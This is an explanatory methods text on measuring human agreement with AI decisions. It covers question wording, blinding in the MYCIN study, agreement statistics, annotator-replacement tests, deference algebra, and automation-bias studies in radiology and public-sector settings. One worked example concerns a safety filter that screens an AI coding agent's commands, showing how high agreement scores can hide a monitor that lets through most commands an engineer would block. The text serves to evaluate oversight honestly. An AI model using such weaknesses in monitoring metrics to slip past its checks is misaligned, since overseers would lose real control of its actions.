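Some people say yes to any question, so a question's wording can change the measured approval rate. Suppose 30 of 100 raters would say yes to anything, and of the other 70, 49 think the advice is right and 21 think it is wrong. If the question is "Is this advice right?", 79 people say yes, and approval appears to be 79%. If it is "Is this advice wrong?", 51 say yes and 49 say no, and approval appears to be 49%. Giving each version to a random half of the raters reveals this effect, and the gap between the two rates, 30 points here, estimates the share of people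 who say yes regardless.

Asking raters for their own decision, such as "How soon should this man see a doctor?", avoids the problem because they can't simply answer yes. The researcher also learns what each rater would have done, and can distinguish a difference of one day from a difference of a month. However, this kind of question takes more thought, and it counts a reasonable alternative as a disagreement. Researchers can reduce the second drawback by also asking raters which other answers would be acceptable, before revealing the system's answer.

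Beck and colleagues used the yes-or-no form. They showed people a figure "according to the AI" and asked, "Is this correct?" Everyone saw the same wording, so the experiment can't show how many people accepted wrong figures out of acquiescence and how many trusted the AI or failed to spot the mistake.

The researchers varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to supply a correction let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The small difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. Neither score is impressive, since rejecting all seven figures would have scored 57%.

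People endorsed more of the AI's answers when disagreeing took more effort. Many real surveys and approval screens have this flaw because they accept a yes with one click but require a written reason for a no. A researcher can remove this incentive to agree by asking for the same information whatever the answer. Alternatively, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and a different group correct the ones the first group rejects.

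Raters also need a way to say that they don't know. Without one, some will guess and others will accept the system's answer, and the researcher can't tell these responses from real opinions. Sweden's census office learned this with its "non-specified" codes for answers too vague to classify. In 1970, administrators feared that coders would overuse these codes, so coders often had to force vague answers into precise categories and made avoidable errors. For the 1975 census, the office encouraged coders to use the codes, then collected fuller information on a sample of those cases. The error rate for occupations fell from 13.5% to almost 8%, although the office had also merged some confusing categories and cut the number of questions to code.

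If a survey offers an "unsure" option, the researcher has to choose whether to include unsure raters in the denominator. If 60 raters endorse a decision, 15 reject it and 25 are unsure, the endorsement rate is 60% of all raters or 80% of those who endorsed or rejected it. The researcher should make this choice before seeing the answers and publish all three counts. Asking raters why they are unsure also helps, because "the record doesn't say whether he smokes" points to a gap in the survey, while "doctors would differ on this" is a finding about the case.

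### Hiding who made the decision

If a rater's opinion of AI affects their judgement, labelling a decision as made by an AI or a person can change its score. Yu and colleagues worried about this after an earlier test of MYCIN on blood infections. The results of that test were hard to interpret because the evaluators were not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

For the meningitis study, the researchers hid the source of each prescription. They gave the same written summary of each patient to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a junior doctor and a medical student. The people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. Together with the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions for each of the ten patients. The researchers put the prescriptions in a standard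 format and a random order.

They then sent the summaries and prescriptions to eight specialists outside Stanford who had published on treating meningitis. None knew that one of the prescribers was a computer program. For each patient, the specialists wrote down their own recommendation before rating each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, the first two ratings count as acceptable.

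| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Patients for whom most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Patients whose treatable infection the drugs did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
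| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's approval rate of 65% looks like good work on very hard cases when compared with the faculty's average of 55.5%. It would have looked alarming if published alone. Including the human prescriptions also made the blinding possible, because evaluators who saw only MYCIN's advice could have guessed its source. However, MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten patients are too few to rank them. The statistical test showed only that the evaluators did not rate all ten prescribers equally, not that MYCIN was the best.

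The last column is based on the infection each patient turned out to have, and it does not follow the ratings closely. Faculty 5 covered every treatable infection but had a lower approval rate than Faculty 1, who missed one. The hospital's own doctors missed none, but often because they prescribed several drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough. Counting only missed infections would have rewarded overprescribing, and the evaluators' opinions were a check on that.

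On MYCIN's scale, "not acceptable" covers very different mistakes. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's choice. Other prescribers gave a patient with tuberculous meningitis drugs that do not work against tuberculosis. Both choices count as "not acceptable", although the second leaves a deadly disease untreated. A separate question about the harm a decision could do would have distinguished them.

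Hiding the author is harder when the system writes in sentences, because many people can recognise a chatbot's style. Researchers can reduce every recommendation to the same few fields, as Yu and colleagues did, and ask raters at the end who they think wrote each one. Some studies should keep the label. For example, a hospital that wants to know how its nurses will respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI has to show them the label.

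### A model questionnaire

The following questions are for doctors rating the advice of triage software. The researcher has mixed the software's recommendations with some written by doctors and a few deliberate errors, all in the same format. Each rater sees the cases in a different random order. Raters answer questions 1 and 2 before they see any recommendation, and they can't go back to change their answers.

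1. "How soon should this person get medical care?" The choices are immediately, today, within two days, within two weeks, no care needed, and "I can't tell", with a space to say why. This gives a measure of independent agreement, and there is no statement for the rater to say yes to.

2. "Which of the other choices would also be acceptable?" This separates a real disagreement from a near miss, without the system's answer influencing what the rater is willing to accept.

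3. "Here is a recommendation for this person. Is it equivalent to yours, different but acceptable, or not acceptable?" An "unsure" choice follows. This measures endorsement on MYCIN's scale. Comparing it with question 2 shows how often raters accept a recommendation that they had ruled out a minute earlier.

4. "If the person followed this recommendation, what is the worst harm that could reasonably result?" The choices run from none, through inconvenience or cost and temporary injury, to permanent injury or death. Every rater answers this for every recommendation, so rejecting one takes no more work than accepting it.

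5. "Here is the reason given for the recommendation. Please answer question 3 again." The researcher asks this about a random sample of the cases, whether or not the rater agreed the first time, and reports the two sets of answers separately.

6. "Which of these recommendations do you think came from a computer?" This comes once, after the last case, and shows whether the blinding worked.

7. "In general, how much would you trust an AI system to do a task like this?" The researcher asks this in a separate survey at least a week earlier, as Beck and colleagues did, so that it doesn't prime people to think about AI while they rate. If the enthusiasts and the sceptics give very different ratings, the overall agreement rate depends on how many of each the researcher happened to recruit.

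## Calculating agreement and comparing it with human disagreement

Suppose a company uses software to allow or block each command that an AI programming agent tries to run. An engineer who can't see the software's decisions reviews 1,000 of the same commands and decides which ones to allow.

| | Engineer allows | Engineer blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software allows | 960 | 20 | 980 |
| Software blocks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
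| Total | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

### Five figures from one table

Percent agreement, the share of decisions that match, is (960 + 5) / 1,000, or 96.5%. Nearly all of this agreement comes from routine commands, such as listing the files in a folder, that hardly anyone would block. Software that allowed every command would offer no protection, but it would match the engineer 975 times and score higher, at 97.5%.

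Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the software and the engineer would match if each kept their own rate of allowing commands but ignored what the commands do. The software allows 98% of commands and the engineer allows 97.5%. By chance, they would both allow 0.98 × 0.975 = 95.55% of commands and both block 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.05%, which makes 95.6% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.965 − 0.956) / (1 − 0.956), or about 0.20, which means their agreement is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

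Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when one answer is very common, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements use up most of the room above it. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, removes this effect. "Prevalence" refers to how common each answer is, and "bias" to any difference in how often the two parties give it. With two possible answers, the formula is:

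PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

This gives 0.93, the kappa that 96.5% agreement would produce if the software and the engineer each blocked half of the commands. With k possible answers, the formula becomes (k × observed agreement − 1) / (k − 1). In both cases, PABAK only rescales percent agreement, so it adds no information.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on hard cases, so chance agreement should be rare when nearly every case is easy. If q is the average of the two blocking rates, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). Here q is 2.25%, so chance agreement is 4.4% and AC1 is (0.965 − 0.044) / (1 − 0.044), or about 0.96.

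Agreement by class means calculating agreement separately for each answer, as in positive and negative percent agreement. Of the 25 commands the engineer would block, the software blocked 5, or 20%. Of the 975 the engineer would allow, it allowed 960, or 98.5%. If neither party's answers are the standard for comparison, a researcher can use a symmetrical version, which divides twice the number of times both parties gave an answer by the sum of the times each party gave it. For blocking, this is 2 × 5 / (20 + 25), or 22%, and for allowing it is 2 × 960 / (980 + 975), or 98%.

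The next table compares this software with software that allows everything, and with a made-up case in which each party blocks about half of the commands and they still agree on 96.5%.

| | Software in the example | Software that allows everything | Blocking about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96.5% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0 | 0.93 |
| PABAK | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
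| Share of the engineer's blocks that the software also blocks | 20% | 0% | 96% |

Percent agreement is the right figure for how often the engineer would have made the same decision. PABAK and AC1 are useful for showing that disagreements are rare even though kappa is low. But the software that blocks nothing scores better on all three, so none should be the main evidence that a safety filter works.

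Kappa shows whether the software and the engineer tend to pick out the same commands, but like percent agreement, it changes with the mix of cases. If a company wants to know how often the software will allow commands its engineer would stop, it needs agreement by class. Here the software allows 20 of the 25 commands the engineer would stop, and one of those 20 might delete the customer database. The simplest way to avoid misleading anyone is to publish the four counts, because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

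### How much the figure could vary

A different 1,000 commands would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation. If the commands are a random sample and unrelated to one another, the interval for the agreement rate is about 95.4% to 97.6%. The figure for blocked commands is much less certain, with an interval of about 9% to 39%, because it is based on only 25 commands.

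Both intervals apply only to this one engineer. A more cautious colleague might have blocked 60 commands, and having the first engineer judge more commands would not reveal that. If the company wants to know what engineers in general would decide, it has to treat both the engineers and the commands as samples.

Suppose 20 engineers judge the same 50 commands and agree with the software in 90% of the resulting 1,000 ratings. Treating these as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence gives a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points either way. But some commands divide people, and some people are strict. If there are C cases and R raters, and every rater judges every case, the variance of the agreement rate is approximately:

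variance between cases / C + variance between raters / R + remaining variance / (C × R)

Suppose agreement has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between commands and 5 between engineers. The three terms are then 0.0225 / 50, 0.0025 / 20 and 0.065 / 1,000. They add up to 0.00064, which gives a margin of error of 5 points instead of 1.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from having so few commands, so adding 50 more would reduce the margin to 3.8 points, while recruiting another 20 engineers would reduce it only to 4.6.

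Cases can also come in clusters. Ten commands that an agent runs while fixing the same bug are closer to one case than to ten, so a researcher should sample whole sessions and calculate the uncertainty from the number of sessions. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new samples from the data many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The computer has to redraw both the raters and the sessions to cover the uncertainty from each.

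Sometimes the raters are everyone whose agreement matters, rather than a sample. If three doctors run a clinic and nobody else will ever use its software, the clinic only needs to know whether those three agree with the software's decisions. A developer who plans to sell the software to other clinics also needs to know whether doctors there would agree.

### Agreement between people

An agreement rate of 80% would be poor for software that adds up invoices, but it might be excellent for software that reads difficult X-rays if two radiologists agree only 75% of the time. Researchers therefore often use the rate at which people agree with each other as a benchmark. The comparison is fair if the people and the system judge the same cases, with the same information and without seeing each other's answers.

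The choice of comparison also affects how good the system looks. Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Their majority answer is correct 89.6% of the time. Software that is also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the doctors', will match that majority on about 74% of cases. If the researcher reports 74% for the software and 68% for the doctors, the software looks better than a doctor even though it is equally accurate. The fair benchmark is how often a fourth doctor would match the same majority.

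A different problem affects the comparison in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied AI agents carrying out scientific tasks, such as identifying an unknown compound. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the steps in the agents' written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and mark the links between them. Three experts then reviewed the annotations for 25 records. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the model performed within the range of human expert judgement.

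The experts almost certainly saw the model's labels. Ríos-García and colleagues report that the experts' answers were heavily skewed towards "correct", which makes sense only if the experts were judging the model's labels. Agreement between the experts also rose from 85.8% to 92.6% after the researchers improved the model's instructions, which would be odd if the experts had been labelling the records from scratch. The 95.7% is therefore best read as how often the experts endorsed the model's label, and the 92.6% as how often two experts gave the same verdict on it.

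This makes it easy for the model to beat the human benchmark. If two experts each reject 4.3% of the labels but never the same ones, each agrees with the model 95.7% of the time, but they agree with each other only 91.4% of the time. If they instead choose which labels to reject at random, they agree with each other 91.8% of the time, barely less than the reported 92.6%. To agree with each other more than with the model, they would have to reject mostly the same labels.

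Kappa between the experts was 0.067, close to what chance would produce. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of rejections and prefer PABAK, which was 0.853. Rare rejections do lower kappa, and the experts seldom disagreed. But the low kappa also reflects a lack of agreement on which labels to reject. Two of the experts each accepted 99.3% of the labels for steps, and their results are consistent with about five rejections in total, none of them shared. These figures would look much the same whether the model's labels are nearly all right or the experts can't reliably spot the wrong ones.

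The experts also differed in strictness. Across steps and links together, one accepted about 90% of the model's annotations, and the other two accepted about 98% and 99.5%. The 95.7% agreement between experts comes from 2,492 comparisons, but these involve only 25 records and three people. With three different experts, the figure could easily have been several points higher or lower.

Matching a human benchmark means little if the benchmark is very low. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two people and five language models to judge whether later astronomy papers had answered a set of research questions. The two people worked independently and blind, and their kappa over 90 items was only 0.17. The models' kappas with the professional annotator ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. A developer could truthfully say that these models agree with an expert at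 least as well as the two people agreed with each other, even though agreement was low in both cases.

Mao instead concludes that the answer categories failed, because two careful people could not consistently apply labels such as "answered" and "partially addressed". The most advanced models agreed with one another much better (kappa 0.60), so a researcher who had compared the models only with each other would have greatly overestimated how reliable their judgements were. Models may interpret the categories in a shared way that people don't.

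### Testing whether a model could replace a rater

Two percentages alone don't show whether the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a formal method, the alternative annotator test, for deciding whether a language model could replace human annotators, the people who label cases. The test requires at least three people to label the same cases.

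Suppose four nurses sort the same 100 callers by urgency. The researcher sets one nurse aside and checks, caller by caller, whether that nurse or the model comes closer to the other three nurses' answers. The researcher then tests statistically whether the model does at least as well as the nurse, within a set margin. The margin is 0.10 if the people are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.20 if they are experts, so a model can fall further short of an expert and still qualify as a replacement. The researcher repeats this for each nurse and corrects for having run four tests. The model passes overall if it passes the test against at least half of the nurses, so it can pass overall even if it fails against the two best.

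Many datasets can't meet the requirement that the same people label every case, because crowd workers come and go. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this requirement, the AltRA-Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror helped to develop. Each case still needs at least three human answers, but they can come from anyone. The standard procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a new sample of cases from the dataset, with repeats allowed.
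2. For each case in the sample, pick three of the human answers at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of its three answers, chosen at random, with the model's answer. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate agreement within each panel across all the cases. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters.
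5. Subtract the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's, then add a margin equal to 10% of the human panel's disagreement, which is 1 minus its agreement.
6. Repeat all of this several hundred times. The model passes if the result of step 5 is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

If the people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. If the people's alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01 and the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.89. The margin is therefore stricter for tasks on which people mostly agree.

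Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated raters, whose true error rates they could set. With 200 cases and four possible answers, models that made fewer errors than the people passed 98% of the time, and models that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 cases, the better models passed 88% of the time. For yes-or-no decisions, the better models passed only 82% of the time, even with 200 cases. A company testing software that only allows or blocks commands should therefore plan for a larger sample.

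The margin becomes too generous when people hardly agree. A simulated model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

On real data, the result depended mostly on the task. The researchers tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard instructions, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. For one dataset of small photographs, the researchers also had the correct labels, so they could check whether passing was related to accuracy. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

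Passing still depends on who the raters were. The test resamples the cases and the answers to each case, but not the raters, so an unusual group of raters stays unusual in every repetition. A pass can also hide differences within the group. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of those models failed among Latinx raters.

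### When people and the model share a bias

In another simulation, Omar and colleagues gave each case a tempting wrong answer, which raters chose in half of their mistakes. When both the people and the model had this bias, models that made more errors than the people passed the AltRA-Test only 2% of the time, and better models always passed. The test could therefore distinguish the two groups even though their errors overlapped with the people's.

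This is only partly reassuring. In these simulations, the people usually gave the right answer, so a model had to be right fairly often to agree with them. But if most nurses treat jaw pain as a dental problem, though it is sometimes a sign of a heart attack, a model that sends callers with jaw pain to a dentist will agree with most of the nurses. Omar and colleagues state that the test can't detect errors the model shares with people.

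They also simulated a bias that only the people had. Better models then passed only 91% of the time, because avoiding that bias made them agree less with the people. The older alternative annotator test did worse. At its usual margin for crowd workers, it passed 18% of the models that made more errors than the people. All of these tests compare models with human answers, so researchers still need to check some cases against an independent standard.

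### When raters change their minds

People also disagree with themselves. At Duke University, 63 researchers from six departments rated a written research idea from 0 to 10 and later rated the same text again. Their average rating rose by 0.44 points. The rise may have been due to chance, since its statistical significance depended on how extreme ratings were handled (p-values ranged from 0.036 to 0.226). Individual researchers' ratings were only moderately consistent between rounds.

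Even a small drift in people's ratings can look like an improvement in what they are rating. The same researchers also rated ideas written by AI. After the first round, the organisers adjusted the software that selected those ideas to match the ratings, and the ideas it selected for the second round scored 0.29 points higher. But ratings of the unchanged idea rose by more than that. After subtracting each person's own drift, the organisers found an average change of −0.16 points (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45), so they had no evidence that the adjustment had helped.

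Repeating some of the same decisions in both surveys takes little effort and helps separate a change in the system from a change in how people judge it. A company that surveys its engineers before and after updating its command filter could put the same 50 decisions by the old filter into both surveys, unlabeled and mixed in with the others. If endorsement of the filter's decisions rises from 90% to 94%, but endorsement of those 50 old decisions also rises by three points, the update probably accounts for about one point of the increase. Fifty decisions give only a rough estimate of how much the engineers' judgments have drifted, so the company would need more of them to be confident about a difference that small.

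## Why agreement can be high when decisions are wrong

When raters see a system's answer before giving their own, some agree because they have judged the case and reached the same conclusion, while others accept the system's answer without judging the case themselves. Simple algebra shows how misleading the agreement rate can be when we don't know how many raters are in each group.

### A simple model of agreement

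Suppose a bank's software marks card payments as genuine or fraudulent, and staff check its decisions. The software is right with probability a. A staff member who judges the same payment alone is right with probability r. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the software is right or wrong.

They agree if both are right or both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same. Independent agreement is therefore:

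I = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the software is right 80% of the time and the staff 85%, both are right on 68% of payments and both are wrong on 3%, so they agree on 71%.

Now suppose that staff see the software's answer first. On a share d of payments they defer to it, and they judge the rest as before. They agree with the software every time they defer, and on a share I of the other payments:

observed agreement = d + (1 − d)I

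The table applies this formula to 1,000 decisions by three versions of the software. The staff's own accuracy is 85% throughout.

| Software's accuracy | Independent agreement | Deference (d) | Observed agreement | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions that staff accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.80 | 91% | 400 | 332 |
| 80% | 71% | 0.70 | 91% | 200 | 149 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 0.53 | 91% | 50 | 30 |

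A manager who knows only that staff agree with 91% of decisions can't tell these versions apart, although staff accept eleven times as many wrong decisions from the worst version as from the best. Even software that was wrong about every payment would reach 91% agreement if staff deferred to it about 90% of the time.

The number of rejections doesn't show how accurate the software is either, since staff reject about 87 decisions in each case. With the least accurate software, 68 of the rejected decisions were wrong, but with the most accurate, only 20 were wrong and staff rejected the other 67 by mistake.

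If staff defer to the software on 70% of payments and the developer halves its errors, from 20% to 10%, observed agreement rises by only two percentage points. Agreement would rise by three points if the software stayed the same but staff became busier and deferred on 80%. A bank that tracked agreement from month to month could easily conclude that the software had improved when staff were overworked and deferring more often.

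### The agreement ceiling

If nobody defers and the software is perfect, the formula reduces to I = r. Staff who are right 85% of the time will agree with perfect software on only 85% of payments, because they disagree with it whenever they make a mistake. They would have to defer to it on 40% of payments to raise the observed agreement rate to 91%. So an agreement rate well above the staff's own accuracy is a reason to suspect that they are deferring, or that they and the software make the same mistakes.

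Shared mistakes can raise agreement a great deal. If s is the share of decisions that both the software and the person get wrong, their agreement without any deference is:

a + r − 1 + 2s

If a bank's staff decide 85% of payments correctly, a program that is right 95% of the time and makes its errors independently of the staff will agree with them on 81.5% of payments. A second program that makes all the same mistakes as the staff, and gets another 5% of payments wrong, is right only 80% of the time but agrees with them on 95% of payments. A bank that chose by agreement rate would buy the second program, which makes four times as many mistakes as the first.

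The largest possible value of s is the smaller of the two error rates, so agreement without deference can't exceed 1 minus the gap between a and r. The 95%-accurate program can reach at most 90% agreement with these staff. Only a program that makes exactly the same mistakes as the staff can reach 100%.

Software trained on the staff's past decisions tends to copy their mistakes, such as blocking the cards of holidaymakers who are simply spending money abroad, so staff may agree with it when it is wrong. Errors can also coincide because the software and the staff use the same incomplete record. If a customer rang another department an hour ago to report a stolen card, and the record doesn't show the call, both the software and the clerk will miss it. A second clerk who read the same record might agree with them, but would have no new information.

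### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats all cases as equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the payments are easy, and the software and the staff each get 98% of those right. On the hard half, the software is right 62% of the time and the staff 72%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but they tend to fail on the same payments, so independent agreement rises from 71% to 76%.

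People may also defer more on hard cases, where the software is more likely to be wrong. If staff in this example deferred on every hard payment and on 40% of the easy ones, they would still defer on 70% overall. But observed agreement would rise from 91% to 99%, and they would catch 6 of the 200 wrong decisions instead of 51. An average rate of deference can therefore make the checking look much better than it is.

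When there are more than two possible answers, a person and the software can both be wrong and still disagree. With five levels of urgency and mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong levels, agreement falls from 71% to 69%. In practice the drop would be even smaller, because people and software that misjudge urgency often miss by one level in the same direction.

Some raters reject decisions because a machine made them. If they do so on a share c of cases, observed agreement becomes d + (1 − d − c)I. If raters rejected one decision in ten for this reason and never deferred, agreement with the 95%-accurate software would fall from 81.5% to 73%.

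The formula also assumes that seeing the system's answer never improves the rater's own judgement, which is sometimes false. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) after seeing an AI's output. Some had trusted the AI over their own first judgement, but about as many said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. It would be unfair to call the second group's changes deference, because those residents had looked again. When residents became more confident without changing their assessment, the main reason was trust in the AI.

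Both accuracies also depend on the reference standard, and the knee X-ray study showed how much changing the standard can change the apparent rate of over-reliance. The value of d fitted to a real study reflects all of these departures, so it is only a rough guide unless the researcher also knows what raters would have answered on their own.

### Evidence that people follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious the image looks. With each image they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. These suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

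| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply in every group when the AI was wrong. At these rates, with 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists were correct about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been correct 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists also followed the AI more than the others did when it put a mammogram in too high a category, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

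The table compares different images, not the same images before and after advice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify, in which case wrong advice caused less of the drop than it seems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

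In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. In the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

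Experience seems to have protected readers completely here but only partly in the mammography experiment. Nine readers are too few to be sure, and some older evidence suggests the opposite. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites work by Povyakalo and colleagues on software that marks suspicious areas for a reader to check. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best readers, who had more right answers to lose.

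False reassurance from an AI may mislead people partly by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the typical reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist who barely looks at a tumour has no evidence against the AI's answer, and may believe they reached the same answer independently.

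### Evidence that people resist it

Much of the contrary evidence comes from experiments that tested whether people follow a machine more readily than they follow a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three, all run in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they had a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm produced the score, and half read that consultants did. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

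In the first two experiments, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. Chance could easily explain the difference. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the odds of following the score were about half as high when it came from an algorithm.

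Timing partly explains that last result. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over a scandal in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, aided by an algorithm that used nationality to flag people for scrutiny. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case without being asked about it by name. Among those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference between algorithm and consultants was small and not statistically significant.

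Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that matches their prejudices. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a typically Dutch one. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test, 0.083 on a two-sided one), and the difference was no larger when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from consultants. The civil servants, tested after the scandal, were less likely to dismiss the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname. If the effect in the public is real, it would weaken human review, because people would be most willing to accept a system's errors when the errors match their own prejudices.

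These experiments are good evidence that people don't place special faith in algorithms, but they don't contradict the radiology results. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and others in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Unthinking acceptance inflates an agreement rate by the same amount whichever label the advice carries. The Dutch participants had a clear written evaluation next to the score, and most of them used it, whereas a radiologist looking for a faint shadow has no such text to read.

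Agreement also varies with people's knowledge and experience of AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

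Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident in AI. However, the experiment counted a switch the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. The average participant identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, close to what guessing would produce, so taking advice was often sensible. The fall at the upper end is also based on fairly few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The experiment shows that reliance varies with background, but it gives weaker evidence about how much of that reliance was a mistake.

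*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey on the same task. The survey group were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

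The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested source and 4.6% from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may be the reason, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public. They also took part three years later than the public. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the two groups in following wrong advice.

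Both groups appeared to reject right advice (44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public) far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals suggest that it covered all AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice of any kind, and the reported total is 516. The 44.4% therefore probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The rates for accepting wrong advice are probably too low for the same reason, because they include people who had already made the AI's mistake on their own and couldn't switch to it.

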